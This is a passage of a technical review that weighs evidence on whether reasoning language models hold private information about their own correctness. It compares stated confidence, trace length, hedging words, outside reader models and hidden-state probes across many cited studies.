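Podolak and Verma ran this test on the DeepSeek model whose reasoning budget they had varied. They gave only its traces to GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, and asked it to predict DeepSeek's answer and stated confidence. At about 3,400 tokens of reasoning, DeepSeek's own confidence had an AUROC of 0.851 and the reader's had 0.841. The rank correlation between the two sets of confidence values was 0.57.

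Podolak and Verma take this as support for their view that DeepSeek cannot access any latent confidence. They think its final percentage largely summarizes the variety of possible answers raised in the trace. The near tie is what we would expect if DeepSeek inferred its confidence from the trace, and it shows that a reader can spot DeepSeek's errors about as well as DeepSeek can. But the two may have relied on different evidence, and a correlation of 0.57 means that they often ranked answers differently.

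### Equal AUROCs can hide different signals

Suppose a model gives two right answers, R1 and R2, and two wrong ones, W1 and W2. The model and a reader each score all four, with higher scores meaning more confidence.

| Answer | Model | Reader | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| R2 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| W1 | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| W2 | 1 | 3 | 4 |

The model ranks the right answer R1 above both wrong answers, W1 and W2, but ranks the other right answer, R2, above only W2. It orders three of the four right-wrong pairs correctly, so its AUROC is 0.75. The reader ranks R2 above both wrong answers but R1 above only W1, which also gives 0.75. Although their AUROCs are equal, their rank correlation is −0.6, and the sum of their scores separates right from wrong perfectly, so each has information that the other lacks.

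DeepSeek and its reader agreed much more than that, but any two scores that both predict correctness will agree to some extent. If half the answers are right, and the scores for right and wrong answers follow normal distributions with equal spread, two scores with AUROCs of 0.851 and 0.841 would have a correlation of about 0.34 even if they had nothing else in common. The actual correlation was 0.57, which suggests that DeepSeek and the reader also tended to agree on which right answers looked shaky and which wrong ones looked convincing. On the same assumptions, however, adding their scores would raise the AUROC to about 0.89. These estimates are crude, because stated confidence takes only a few round values and has many ties, but they show that two scores with nearly equal AUROCs can each contain substantial information that the other lacks.

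### Whether the model's report adds anything

A better test is whether the model's own report helps to predict correctness once the reader's score is known. Researchers could fit the equation

log odds of a correct answer = α + β × (reader's score) + γ × (model's score)

to some of the answers and check its predictions on the rest. If γ is zero, the model's report adds nothing to what the reader got from the trace. If γ is positive, the report contains something that the reader missed.

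γ could be positive even if the model and the reader both infer confidence from the same text. Each would make its own small errors, and combining two noisy estimates usually gives a better one. A second outside reader of similar ability provides a control. If the model has a private signal, its report should add more to the first reader's score than the second reader's score does. But the model's report may also add more because the model knows more about the subject than the readers do.

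A reader's own knowledge can also distort the comparison in the other direction. GPT-4o-mini can probably answer many of the factual questions itself, and the question is usually clear from the trace. It could therefore identify a wrong answer and give it low confidence even if nothing in the trace suggests doubt. Its AUROC of 0.841 would then overstate how much the trace reveals. Researchers could estimate this effect by giving the reader only the question and answer, then measuring how much its AUROC improves when they add the trace.

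A reader may be able to recover the model's confidence from the trace even if the model didn't use the trace to produce it. Internal uncertainty could put doubts into the trace and separately lower the stated confidence, in which case the reader's estimate would still match the model's. Podolak and Verma's result is therefore evidence that the trace reveals a good deal about likely errors, but it can't establish that the model has no other access to its uncertainty.

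### Trace length as a measure of confidence

A reader can use a trace's length as a signal of confidence without understanding its content. *Trace Length is a Simple Uncertainty Signal in Reasoning Models* (Devic, Peale and colleagues, 2025) treats a shorter trace as a sign of higher confidence. It covers six reasoning models built on Qwen2.5, four with 32 billion parameters and two with 7 billion, on ten datasets and with three ways of asking for confidence. For every model, the AUROC of trace length was on average within about 0.03 of the AUROC of stated confidence.

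Trace length and stated confidence were only loosely correlated, so Devic and colleagues put them on the same scale and added them. For the larger models, the sum outperformed each measure alone in 110 of 120 combinations of model, dataset and prompt. This tests whether the simplest possible outside reader, who only measures the trace's length, can add information to the model's stated confidence. Stated confidence was expected to improve on length, since a trace contains much more than its length. The improvement in the other direction is more informative, because it means that these models fail to use evidence that an outside reader could get just by measuring the trace.

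Reinforcement learning can widen this gap. Devic and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter chat model on maths problems with GRPO, a standard algorithm, and with a variant that removes GRPO's tendency to encourage long wrong answers. With the variant, trace length became a better predictor of errors (its average AUROC rose from 0.558 to 0.591), while stated confidence became a worse one (its average AUROC fell from 0.618 to 0.569). GRPO had similar effects.

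Hard questions tend to need more steps, so trace length might only reflect difficulty. To check, Devic and colleagues took 10,000 maths problems that GPT-4o had sorted into difficulty levels. Within each level, both trace length and stated confidence still predicted errors better than chance. But the levels are broad, and a problem that GPT-4o rates as easy may be hard for another model.

Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, disputes their view that reasoning training makes length a useful signal. On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, the average AUROC of length was 0.872 for four models that reasoned first and 0.878 for four that did not. Gemma-3-27B, which has had no reasoning training, had the highest value. Althoubi argues that answer format matters more than reasoning training. The AUROC of length was between 0.757 and 0.965 on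 open-ended maths, where length varies widely, and between 0.521 and 0.798 on multiple-choice questions.

Format is probably part of the explanation. Althoubi describes the earlier study's datasets as knowledge and multiple-choice benchmarks on which length barely varies. But one of Devic and colleagues' models reached 0.81 on TriviaQA, which has no answer options, so length can also be a strong signal for short factual answers.

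Althoubi also found that, for all eight models, length did worse on the other four benchmarks than on MATH-500, by 0.079 to 0.220. A reader who has learned what a long trace means for one kind of problem may therefore misjudge traces for another kind.

Braun, Loose and colleagues (2026), in *U-Space*, sorted outputs into ten groups by length and measured how well various scores predicted errors within each group. The AUROC of length fell from 0.686 to 0.524, though much of that drop was inevitable because outputs in the same group hardly differ in length. The AUROC of the average entropy of the next-token probabilities along the trace fell by only 0.015, from 0.673, so this entropy contains information about errors that a word count misses. The probabilities do not appear in the text, but a reader who follows the argument might still recover that information.

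### Counting expressions of doubt

Some words in the trace indicate confidence slightly better than its length does. Devic and colleagues looked for "forking tokens", such as "maybe", "perhaps" and "wait", which tend to occur where the model could plausibly have continued in many ways. For OpenThinker2-32B, one of their reasoning models, counting the 50 tokens with the highest entropy gave an average AUROC of 0.738, compared with 0.728 for length. Counting just one token, usually "maybe", gave 0.724, although the researchers picked the token that worked best on each dataset.

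Long traces contain more of every common word, so these counts may again be measuring length. Across datasets, the median correlation between forking-token counts and length was above 0.8 for the two reasoning models that Devic and colleagues examined. Althoubi concludes that hedge counts are a proxy for length, because a count of hedging expressions in Qwen3-8B's answers to MATH-500 had an AUROC of 0.807, which fell to 0.474 after removing the part of the count that length could predict.

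That conclusion is a little too strong, because the number of hedges per unit of length still scored 0.611. Removing the effect of length may also remove too much, since an internally uncertain model may both hedge more and reason for longer. If so, length also reflects that uncertainty, and removing its effect discards some of the information in the hedges.

*Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* (2026) provides some evidence that hedging is related to whether an answer is right, even after accounting for trace length. On H-ARC, a set of abstract grid puzzles, traces with wrong answers had 0.44 more hedges per 1,000 characters than traces with right answers, after adjusting for trace length, the model and the question (p = 0.0007). Because the analysis adjusts for the question, differences in difficulty between questions can't explain this. On a second task the estimated difference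 was larger, at 0.82, but too imprecise to rule out no difference or one in the opposite direction (p = 0.33).

A count also doesn't show whether a later check resolves the doubt. *SELFDOUBT* tries to account for this with a hedge-to-verify ratio, which measures whether explicit self-checking offsets the doubts in the trace. The paper proposes the ratio partly because stated confidence and trace length work inconsistently across models.

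### Whether the wording tracks internal confidence

On the mediated account, doubtful wording should accompany low internal confidence. Gani, Meskin and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models*. They had Gemini-2.5-Flash rate how decisive each step of a trace sounds, from 0 to 1, and compared the ratings with three estimates of the reasoning model's internal confidence.

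DeepConf measures how concentrated the next-token probabilities are. Recurrent Confidence Chain (RCC) combines token probabilities with hidden states and carries confidence over from earlier steps. The sampling method reruns the model ten times from the start of a step and counts how many continuations are consistent with the original step.

Over whole traces, the decisiveness of the wording had a rank correlation of 0.631 with DeepConf but only 0.104 with sampling. For individual steps, the correlations were 0.445 for DeepConf, 0.210 for RCC and 0.163 for sampling. So how closely the wording tracks internal confidence depends heavily on which measure of confidence researchers use.

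The stronger link with DeepConf may come partly from the hedges themselves. Devic and colleagues found that words such as "maybe" tend to appear where the next-token probabilities are spread out, so a step with several of them will tend to have both a low decisiveness rating and a low DeepConf score. The connection between text and internal state would then be real but local. The weak correlation with sampling suggests that wording is a poor guide to whether the model would take the same step again.

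Gani and colleagues also compared two chat models with versions tuned on reasoning traces from DeepSeek-R1. The table shows average values on SuperGPQA.

| Model | Decisiveness | RCC | DeepConf |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, chat | 0.804 | 0.841 | 0.739 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, reasoning-tuned | 0.463 | 0.888 | 0.787 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, chat | 0.959 | 0.911 | 0.909 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, reasoning-tuned | 0.584 | 0.925 | 0.822 |

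The reasoning-tuned models sounded much less decisive. Gani and colleagues conclude that this training makes models sound more cautious without lowering their internal confidence. That fits Llama well, since both of its internal estimates rose. It fits Qwen less well, since its DeepConf score fell by almost 0.09, although its decisiveness fell by far more.

If models pick up hedging as a style, anyone who takes the hedges at face value, including a model reading its own trace, will underestimate how confident the models are. Hedging could still be useful for comparing traces, because a model that hedges everywhere may hedge even more when it is unsure. A reader who knows how much the model usually hedges could allow for that.

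Gani and colleagues also tried telling the models in the prompt that they had good awareness of their own thinking and privileged access to their internal confidence. Accuracy improved, but the match between wording and internal confidence hardly changed.

### Training a model to report and training a reader

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained models to state calibrated confidence and compared them with separately trained readers. Their reward is

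R = c − (q − c)²,

where q is the stated confidence and c is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. If an answer has probability p of being correct, the expected reward is highest when q equals p, and is then p − p(1 − p) = p². This increases with p, so the model does best by giving the answer it considers most likely and stating its true chance of being right.

The choice of penalty matters because, with a logarithmic penalty, the model could sometimes earn more by giving an answer it knew to be wrong and stating zero confidence. That would earn 0, while an answer with a 50% chance of being right would earn 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average.

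Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with this reward on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several paragraphs. They trained another copy with a reward for correct answers only. They also trained a classifier that used the question and the second copy's full output, including its reasoning, to predict whether the answer was right. The classifier was unusually well prepared for an outside reader because it started from the same base model and was trained on labelled examples.

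| Source of confidence | HotpotQA AUROC | HotpotQA ECE | Other datasets AUROC | Other datasets ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness-only model's own report | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| Classifier reading that model's output | 0.66 | 0.07 | 0.58 | 0.24 |
| Calibration-trained model's own report | 0.69 | 0.03 | 0.68 | 0.21 |

The correctness-only model's stated confidence was useless for spotting errors, but the classifier found evidence of them in the question and the model's output. The gap was larger in the maths experiments, where the AUROC was 0.47 for the model's stated confidence and 0.78 for the classifier. An outside reader can therefore spot errors much better than the model itself, probably because the model never learned to turn the evidence in the text into a number.

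The probability that the correctness-only model assigned to its answer tokens also predicted its errors on HotpotQA, with an AUROC of 0.72. So both the text and the token probabilities contained information about the model's errors that its stated confidence did not reflect.

After calibration training, the model's own report was slightly better than the classifier on HotpotQA and clearly better on other datasets. Damani and colleagues suggest that shared representations may be one reason, since the model can use what it computed while solving the problem. This would be a form of direct access, but the comparison doesn't isolate it, because the classifier judged a different model's outputs and the calibration-trained model wrote an analysis of its own uncertainty before giving a number. On maths, the classifier did better than the calibration-trained model (0.78 against 0.67). The two were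 level when that model was first trained on 500 uncertainty analyses written by DeepSeek-R1.

Damani and colleagues tested how much the written uncertainty analysis matters by telling the calibration-trained model to leave it out. ECE rose from 0.03 to 0.09 on HotpotQA and from 0.21 to 0.26 on the other datasets. When they asked the correctness-only model to write an analysis, its ECE fell from 0.37 to 0.34 on HotpotQA and from 0.46 to 0.39 on the others. They report that experiments with separate classifiers also suggest the written analysis is useful. In both models, however, the analysis made less difference than the training reward did.

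They also had the calibration-trained model write several different analyses of the same answer, and its confidence usually varied little between them. If the doubts in each analysis determined the confidence, we would expect more variation. The text of the solution or an internal signal seems to have mostly determined the confidence before the model started the analysis.

### What stated confidence adds to the path of the trace

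In *Measuring Black-Box Confidence via Reasoning Trajectories*, Boubnovski Martell, Stoisser and colleagues (2026) ran an added-value test on Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Llama 3.3 70B, using questions from GPQA, MMLU-Pro and the medical exam MedQA. One of two other models proposed possible answers to each question, which gave 18 combinations of benchmark, reasoning model and proposer.

They had each model read its own trace and rate its answer from 0 to 100, then compared this stated confidence with two other measures. For "geometry", they split each trace into overlapping windows of 30 words and used an embedding model to turn each window into a vector, so that passages with similar meanings get similar vectors. They then measured how close the second-to-last window was to each proposed answer. They skipped the last window because it often restates the model's answer. "Coverage"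 measures whether the proposer's suggestions include the right answer, and doesn't use the trace.

Coverage was the best single predictor, with a median AUC of 0.73, followed by geometry at 0.67 and stated confidence at 0.59. Combining all three gave 0.78. Adding coverage to the other two measures significantly improved prediction in all 18 combinations, while adding geometry did so in 16 and adding stated confidence in only 6. In most cases, a model's rating of its own trace added little to the other two measures.

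This was a hard test for stated confidence. Coverage depends on a judge model that compares the proposed answers with the correct one, which an ordinary reader would not have. The study also counts a success when the proposed answer closest to the trace is correct. This can happen only if the correct answer was proposed, so coverage has a built-in advantage. The model was rating its own answer, which occasionally differed from the closest proposed one. Some benchmarks were also small (GPQA had 198 questions), so the study could have missed a modest contribution from stated confidence.

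Stated confidence did better in some cases. For Claude on MedQA it was the best single measure, at 0.76. Measures based on geometry or on agreement between samples indicated more confidence when none of the model's attempts had found the right answer than when at least one had. Stated confidence did not have this consistent bias, though it was close to chance at telling the two situations apart.

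Even where stated confidence added information, that information may have come from the trace. Boubnovski Martell and colleagues had each model reread its trace before rating it, and a large language model can pick up on aspects of an argument that a distance between vectors doesn't measure. A fairer comparison would use ratings from a different model of similar ability that read the same traces.

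## Whether a model holds information about its own correctness that others lack

The direct-access account depends on three claims. First, a model's hidden states contain information about whether its answer is right. Second, this information is private, meaning that a model with different weights could not recover it from the same text. Third, the model uses the information when it states its confidence. Evidence for the first claim is common, and researchers sometimes describe it as if it established all three.

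Researchers have used two comparisons to test whether a model has private information about its own correctness. They check whether the model predicts its own success better than other models predict it, and whether its hidden states predict its success better than the text it has written does.

### Models that judge themselves and each other

Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Generalized Correctness Models*, had two chat models, Qwen2.5-72B and Llama3-70B, judge their own and each other's answers on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. They fine-tuned each judge on about 10,000 graded answers from the model it judged (the target), then tested it on about 3,500 other questions. The judge's confidence was the probability it gave to "yes" when asked whether the target was right, which is a trained score rather than a stated confidence.

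In one setting, the judge saw the question and the target's full response. In the other, it saw only the question and predicted whether the target would answer correctly. Hiding the response stops a judge from using its own knowledge of the subject to spot wrong answers.

| Judge | Target | AUROC, response hidden | AUROC, response shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | Qwen | 0.763 | 0.838 |
| Llama | Qwen | 0.732 | 0.784 |
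| Qwen | Llama | 0.753 | 0.875 |
| Llama | Llama | 0.747 | 0.788 |

When shown the response, Qwen judged both models' answers more accurately than Llama did. Xiao and colleagues attribute this to Qwen's greater knowledge, since it scored 83.5% on the exam and Llama scored 78.3%.

With the response hidden, the paper describes the two judges as about equally good, mainly on the basis of accuracy. Qwen predicted its own results with 83.1% accuracy, and Llama predicted Qwen's with 82.8%. However, always predicting success would have scored about 83.5%, so these accuracies are little evidence of skill in either judge. Qwen had the higher AUROC on both models' results, by 0.031 on its own and 0.006 on Llama's. Averaging each model's advantage on its own results (0.031 for Qwen and −0.006 for Llama) cancels out Qwen's general superiority and leaves an own-model advantage of about 0.013. The same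 calculation for two pairs of smaller models gives 0.009 and 0.005. Differences this small could easily be noise, but they don't rule out a weak private signal.

With the response shown, the calculated disadvantage is about 0.017 for the large pair and 0.014 for a small one. This is probably because a model with a false belief will both give the wrong answer and judge it correct, while another model may not share the belief. In a further test without fine-tuning, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-3-4B each ranked their own answers less accurately than they ranked those of any of the four other models.

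Xiao and colleagues conclude that estimating confidence is a general skill that models learn from records of past performance and can apply to one another. They trained one copy of Qwen3-8B on graded answers from eight models and another only on Qwen3-8B's own graded answers. The first copy was better at predicting whether Qwen3-8B's answers were correct (AUROC 0.867 against 0.835). It also did better on Phi-3-mini, whose answers it had never seen, than a copy trained specifically on Phi-3-mini's answers (0.876 against 0.853).

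Neither comparison tests private access against a record of performance, because the first judge was also a copy of Qwen3-8B. It had any private access that the second had, and it trained on eight times as many answers. Llama3-70B provides a better comparison. The eight-model judge reached 0.849 on Llama3-70B's answers, while Llama3-70B reached 0.788 when trained to judge itself. Any private knowledge that Llama3-70B had helped less than the extra training examples given to a much smaller model.

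For Llama-3.1-8B, the same judge's AUROC rose from 0.781 with only the question to 0.852 with the chosen answer added and 0.890 with the full response. So the wording and explanation helped even when the judge already had the chosen answer, which fits how well GPT-4o-mini did when reading DeepSeek's traces.

### Questions on which models disagree

Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues argue in *Masked by Consensus* (2026) that comparisons like these can hide private knowledge, because models tend to succeed and fail on the same questions. The three models they studied, Qwen-2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B, matched in success or failure on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of maths problems.

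Suppose Gemma's hidden states perfectly predict whether Gemma will be right but contain no information about Llama. They will still correctly predict whether Llama will be right on 80% of the factual questions. Llama's own states may contain an equally good signal about Llama, but a comparison over all the questions will understate how much that signal adds.

Ashuach and colleagues trained linear probes to predict whether a target model would answer correctly, using hidden states at the end of the question from either the target or another model. Across all questions, the target's own states had no consistent advantage. Gemma's states predicted its own correctness somewhat better than other models' states did on factual questions, but they were also usually the best at predicting the other models' correctness.

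The researchers then tested the probes only on questions that one model got right and the other got wrong, but still trained them on all the questions. When the models disagree, "Llama is right" means the same as "Gemma is wrong", so a probe trained only on disagreements could find Gemma's signal about its own correctness, reverse it, and appear to detect information about Llama's. Across all the questions, Gemma is usually right when Llama is, so a probe trained on them does not learn to reverse the signal.

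On the factual disagreements, the target model's own states predicted its correctness better than other models' states did in all nine combinations of model and dataset, but they had no advantage in mathematics. The reported factual advantage of about 5% is a share of the remaining distance to a perfect score, not a difference in AUROC. When the larger Qwen-3-32B was added as a rival, the own-state advantage for the three original models was between 0.015 and 0.034.

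The underlying scores were also low. For Llama on TriviaQA, the advantage of 0.018 was 3.5% of the gap between the rival probe's score and a perfect score. The rival probe must therefore have scored about 0.49 and the own-state probe about 0.50, which is no better than guessing. These figures average over all the layers probed, including early ones that hold little useful information. Comparing the best layers gives Gemma an advantage of 0.081 on TriviaQA, where its own-state probe scores about 0.56.

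The method also puts the probe on the other model's states at a disadvantage. Suppose Gemma has a private signal of its own correctness and Llama has none. A probe on Gemma's states may learn to use Gemma's signal to predict Llama's success, because this works on most questions. On the disagreements, the same signal gives the wrong prediction, so a probe on Llama's states can score higher even if those states contain nothing private. Ashuach and colleagues argue that the disagreements are not simply harder questions, because greater difficulty should hurt both probes equally and the other model's probe loses more accuracy, but a reversed signal would also produce that larger drop.

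This objection only weakens the result. Each of the three models beat the better of its two rivals, which would be hard to explain if only one model had a signal specific to itself. The experiment is therefore reasonable evidence that some models hold such signals about facts, but weaker evidence that every model does.

The difference between facts and mathematics is plausible. Whether Llama can correctly name who set up the council of 500 depends on what it retained from training. Another model can classify the question as obscure, but it can't determine whether Llama stored the answer, Cleisthenes. The difficulty of a maths problem is easier to judge from the problem itself. The factual advantage was near zero in the early layers and grew from roughly a third of the way through the network, which Ashuach and colleagues consider consistent with a model retrieving facts from memory.

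Familiarity with the topic accounts for a large part of the signal the probes found. The researchers reduced each question to its names and nouns and trained new probes on the model's response to those alone. On TriviaQA, these probes kept 75% of the original probes' above-chance performance.

All these probes read the model's states before it had written anything, so they test only its confidence before reasoning. The result doesn't rule out a private signal that appears only as the model reasons. This limitation matters most in mathematics, where a model can fail because of a mistake partway through its working.

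### Predicting one's own behaviour

Models have a clearer advantage when they predict what they will do than when they predict whether they will be right. In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) asked models about their responses to hypothetical prompts, such as what the second character of their output would be. The models had to answer without first reasoning in text.

The researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.1 70B and GPT-4o to predict Llama's behaviour, each on 30,000 examples. On new kinds of prompts, Llama predicted itself with 48.5% accuracy and GPT-4o predicted Llama with 31.8%. With the roles reversed, GPT-4o predicted itself with 49.4% accuracy and Llama predicted GPT-4o with 36.6%. Because each model predicted itself better than the other model did, a difference in general ability cannot explain the results. More training data did not close the gap, since GPT-4o's accuracy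 at predicting Llama levelled off at about 35% after 10,000 examples.

Binder and colleagues then changed GPT-4o's behaviour by fine-tuning it on 1,000 responses from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, without giving it new examples of predicting itself. On prompts where its behaviour had changed, its predictions matched the new behaviour 35.4% of the time and the old behaviour 21.7% of the time.

They suggest that a model does this by self-simulation. It internally works out the output it would give, then the requested property of that output. This would explain why the models could not predict the sentiment of a film review they would write or the name of their story's main character, since a model can anticipate one word internally but not several paragraphs.

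Self-simulation does not reveal whether a model's answer is correct. In the earlier example, Qwen3-14B named York instead of Glasgow as the European City of Culture. A model that simulates that answer can identify its second letter as "o", but nothing in the word "York" shows that the answer is wrong. Binder and colleagues acknowledge this difference, noting that correctness depends on a truth the model cannot access directly.

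The simulation could still help with confidence if it included the probabilities of alternative answers. If York were only slightly more likely than Glasgow, the model could report low confidence. Some evidence suggests that models can do this. When Llama predicted the second character of an animal name it would produce, its predicted probabilities differed from its actual behaviour by 8.7 points on average, compared with 21.3 points for a version of Llama trained to predict GPT-4o. The training examples contained only the most likely output for each prompt, so the model had not learned these probabilities from them.

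The advantage disappeared on a task closer to confidence. Binder and colleagues trained models to predict whether a model's answers would be swayed by hints or follow-up questions such as "Are you sure?" Llama predicted its own behaviour with 74.5% accuracy, but GPT-4o predicted Llama's with 76.5%. Llama apparently could not tell how firmly it would hold to its answers any better than another model could.

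Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Me, Myself, and π*, found that models without fine-tuning predicted themselves better than other models predicted them, across models and tasks (p = 0.021). The tasks included predicting a particular word of the model's own response, predicting its eventual choice in an ethical dilemma, and identifying which of five paraphrased questions had produced a given response.

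The dilemma task is relevant to reasoning models because it asks a model to predict the outcome of its own reasoning. Naphade and colleagues had GPT-5.2 choose after reasoning, choose immediately, and predict immediately what it would choose after reasoning. The predictions were closer to the reasoned choices than the immediate choices were. GPT-5.2 may have had some information about where its reasoning would lead, but the request for a prediction may instead have made it analyze the dilemma more carefully. They suggest a similar explanation, conjecturing that the prediction prompt leads to a broader analysis of the dilemma because it spread attention more widely over the text in Qwen3-32B.

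### The problem of similar models

In *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025) object that a model may predict itself well only because no other model is as similar to it. GPT-4o and Llama differ in their training data and much else, so a model more like Llama might have predicted Llama as well as Llama predicted itself.

They measured what 21 open models knew about grammar in two ways. The direct measure was the difference between the log probabilities a model assigned to a grammatical sentence and a nearly identical ungrammatical one. For the indirect measure, they asked the model questions such as which sentence was better English. If a model consults its own probabilities when it answers, its answers should match those probabilities better than they match a very similar model's. Some of the models were versions of OLMo that differed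 only in their initial random weights.

Song and colleagues found that a model's answers matched the probabilities of similar models better than those of dissimilar ones. After adjusting for similarity, they found no additional match between a model's answers and its own probabilities. Even within a single model, the correlation between answers and probabilities was at most 0.25. They found the same pattern when models chose between two possible next words, including in random sequences of words where neither choice was correct.

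This strict control may remove some of what it is meant to detect. If a model predicts its output by simulating itself, a near-copy can run the same simulation and predict almost as well. Adjusting for similarity will then make the model's success look like a result of resemblance. The test can therefore show that a model has no access that its near-copies lack, but the model may still have information that is unavailable to a user or to another company's model. That weaker kind of privacy is enough for stated confidence to add information to the trace.

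The experiments also differ in whether the models were fine-tuned. Song and colleagues tested models without fine-tuning, and Binder and colleagues found that before fine-tuning, their models predicted their own behaviour little better than always guessing the most common response would. Models might therefore need training before they can report this kind of information. The test in which GPT-4o's behaviour changed also partly answers the objection, because the changed model's predictions fitted its own behaviour better than that of the old GPT-4o, even though the two were closely related.

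The objection applies more strongly to Naphade and colleagues' benchmark. It compared models from several companies, whose outputs on these tasks differed widely by design, so a model could have an advantage simply because the other models were less similar to it.

### Probing hidden states during reasoning

Researchers can study the signal as the trace develops by comparing a model's hidden states with its text. A long trace often reaches several intermediate answers. In *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) divided traces from six open reasoning models wherever words such as "wait" or "alternatively" marked a new line of reasoning. They had another model extract the answer from each part and judge whether it was correct, then trained a probe to predict that judgement from the hidden state at the end of the part.

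For the R1-Distill model based on Llama-8B, the probe's AUROC was 0.82 on GSM8K (school maths problems), 0.84 on the harder MATH set and 0.67 on logic puzzles. The probes were well calibrated, with an ECE of 0.10 or less in most cases. They transferred well between the two maths sets but badly from maths to logic, with an AUROC of 0.56 to 0.63. A probe trained on the ordinary Llama-3.1-8B chat model did much worse, which suggests that training on long traces strengthens the signal or makes it easier to extract.

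The signal was present before the model wrote its intermediate answer. On MATH, the probe was 65% accurate a tenth of the way through a line of reasoning, 69% halfway through, and 79% at its best.

Zhang and colleagues also used the probe to stop the model once an answer looked reliable, which cut token use by up to 24% without reducing accuracy. The model had been checking answers that its hidden states already indicated were probably correct, so it did not fully use this information to decide when to stop.

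These results show that hidden states contain information about correctness, but not that others lack this information. At the end of a line of reasoning, the text includes both the working and the answer, so a good mathematician or another model could check them.

Probing earlier avoids that problem, but an early probe may detect only the difficulty of the question. David (2025), in *Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models*, predicted whether Qwen3-8B would solve a maths problem from its hidden states after four tokens of reasoning. The AUROC was 0.84, while a baseline using next-token uncertainty and text length never exceeded 0.59.

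Half the problems came from an easy group, of which the model solved 85.1%, and half from a hard group, of which it solved 32.1%. Predicting correctness from the group alone would give an AUROC of about 0.77. The probe scored 0.77 within the easy group and 0.72 within the hard group, so it detected more than the difference between the groups. But problems within a group also vary in difficulty. The researcher limited responses to 512 tokens, so the model may have failed many problems because it ran out of space.

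### An error signal that a word count misses

Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, directly compared hidden states with text. They trained a probe on hidden states from traces of 100 maths problems and tested it on others. For Qwen2.5-3B, a small chat model prompted to reason step by step, the probe predicted errors from the complete trace with an AUROC of 0.953. The model's stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.674. It averaged 4.55 out of 5 for wrong traces and 4.87 for right ones.

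When they used only the first reasoning step, the probe reached 0.787, compared with 0.590 for a classifier that read the same step as text. They describe the difference of about 0.20 as information that the model conceals.

The first-step result came from only 89 traces, and its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.634 to 0.840. In the same test, the probe scored 0.800 on complete traces, compared with 0.953 in the larger test.

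A bigger weakness is the text classifier, which represented each step by its words, giving more weight to words that are rare in other steps. It ignored word order and had no mathematical knowledge, so it treated "divide both sides by x" and "divide x by both sides" as identical. The probe used states from a three-billion-parameter model that had learned a good deal of mathematics. The comparison shows that word counts miss some information in the first step, but a competent reader might still find it in the text.

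Problem difficulty may explain part of the result too. Yuan and colleagues sampled five traces for each of 50 problems and compared right and wrong traces for the same problem. For Qwen2.5-3B, the probe's average error score was 0.481 for wrong traces and 0.278 for right ones, though only 18 problems had traces of both kinds. For Qwen2.5-14B, the difference was much smaller (0.502 for wrong traces and 0.454 for right ones).

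The only reasoning model in the study was a 7-billion-parameter R1-Distill. Its first-step AUROC was 0.686, but in the same-problem comparison the difference was slightly in the wrong direction and not statistically significant. That comparison could use only 14 problems, so it was a weak test, but the study provides no evidence that the first-step signal in reasoning models reflects more than problem difficulty.

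The probe's weak results at selecting answers raise the same doubt. The researchers sampled 12 traces per problem and kept the one with the lowest error score from the probe. For Qwen2.5-3B, this gave 62% accuracy, compared with 56% for a random choice and 75% for the most common answer. For the 7B model, the probe did slightly worse than random choice (70% against 72%), although at least one of the 12 traces was right for 91% of problems. A probe that could reliably distinguish right from wrong traces for the same problem should have done much better. Its high AUROC across problems probably comes largely from identifying hard problems.

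### Why the strength of the reader matters

Kirin (2026), in *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, gave the same text to several readers. The model, Ouro-RLTT, has 2.6 billion parameters and is "looped", meaning it passes each token through the same 48 layers four times. It answered synthetic logic questions with true, false or unknown. Kirin kept only responses that stated no answer in their first 48 tokens, then tried to predict from those tokens whether the eventual answer was correct.

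| What predicted correctness | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Probe on hidden states | 0.758 |
| DeBERTa, a language model fine-tuned to read the text | 0.770 |
| Word-count classifier | 0.641 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, fine-tuned to read the text | 0.552 |
| Probabilities of the tokens written | 0.515 |

If the study had used only the word-count classifier or Qwen to read the text, the hidden states would have appeared to contain a good deal that the text lacked. That advantage disappeared when DeBERTa read the same text. The hidden states also stayed the same across comparisons, so the only difference was which model read the text.

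The text and the model's weights determine its hidden states, so a probe of those states outperforms a reader of the text when the model has computed something useful that the reader could not work out. The model might have used unusual knowledge stored in its weights, or only ordinary competence that the reader lacks. A comparison with a weak reader cannot distinguish these possibilities.

DeBERTa's result depended on which of Ouro's answers was counted. Ouro often keeps writing after it answers, and may then give another answer. When Kirin counted the first answer instead of the last, DeBERTa's AUROC dropped to 0.523, while the probe's was 0.777. A model that reads the text can therefore fail because of how researchers label its data or train it, even when another version of the test suggests that the text contains enough information.

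Kirin also checked difficulty and found that the number of reasoning steps a question required and the length of the prompt predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.686. On a second set of 1,164 questions, a baseline with token probabilities and more facts about the question predicted correctness about as well as the hidden states (0.681 against 0.683). Combining the baseline with the hidden states raised the AUROC to 0.734, but the confidence interval for the improvement just included zero.

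Comparing a right and a wrong answer to the same question removes the effect of difficulty. The probe gave the right answer the higher score in 74% of 73 such pairs. DeBERTa did so in 72% and the word-count classifier in 75%, so even a simple classifier could detect the signal in the text. In most pairs, the wrong answer came earlier in the response than the right one. Across a larger sample, the probe was 76% accurate in those pairs but only 52% in the others. The probe seems to have detected that the model was about to settle on an answer too quickly.

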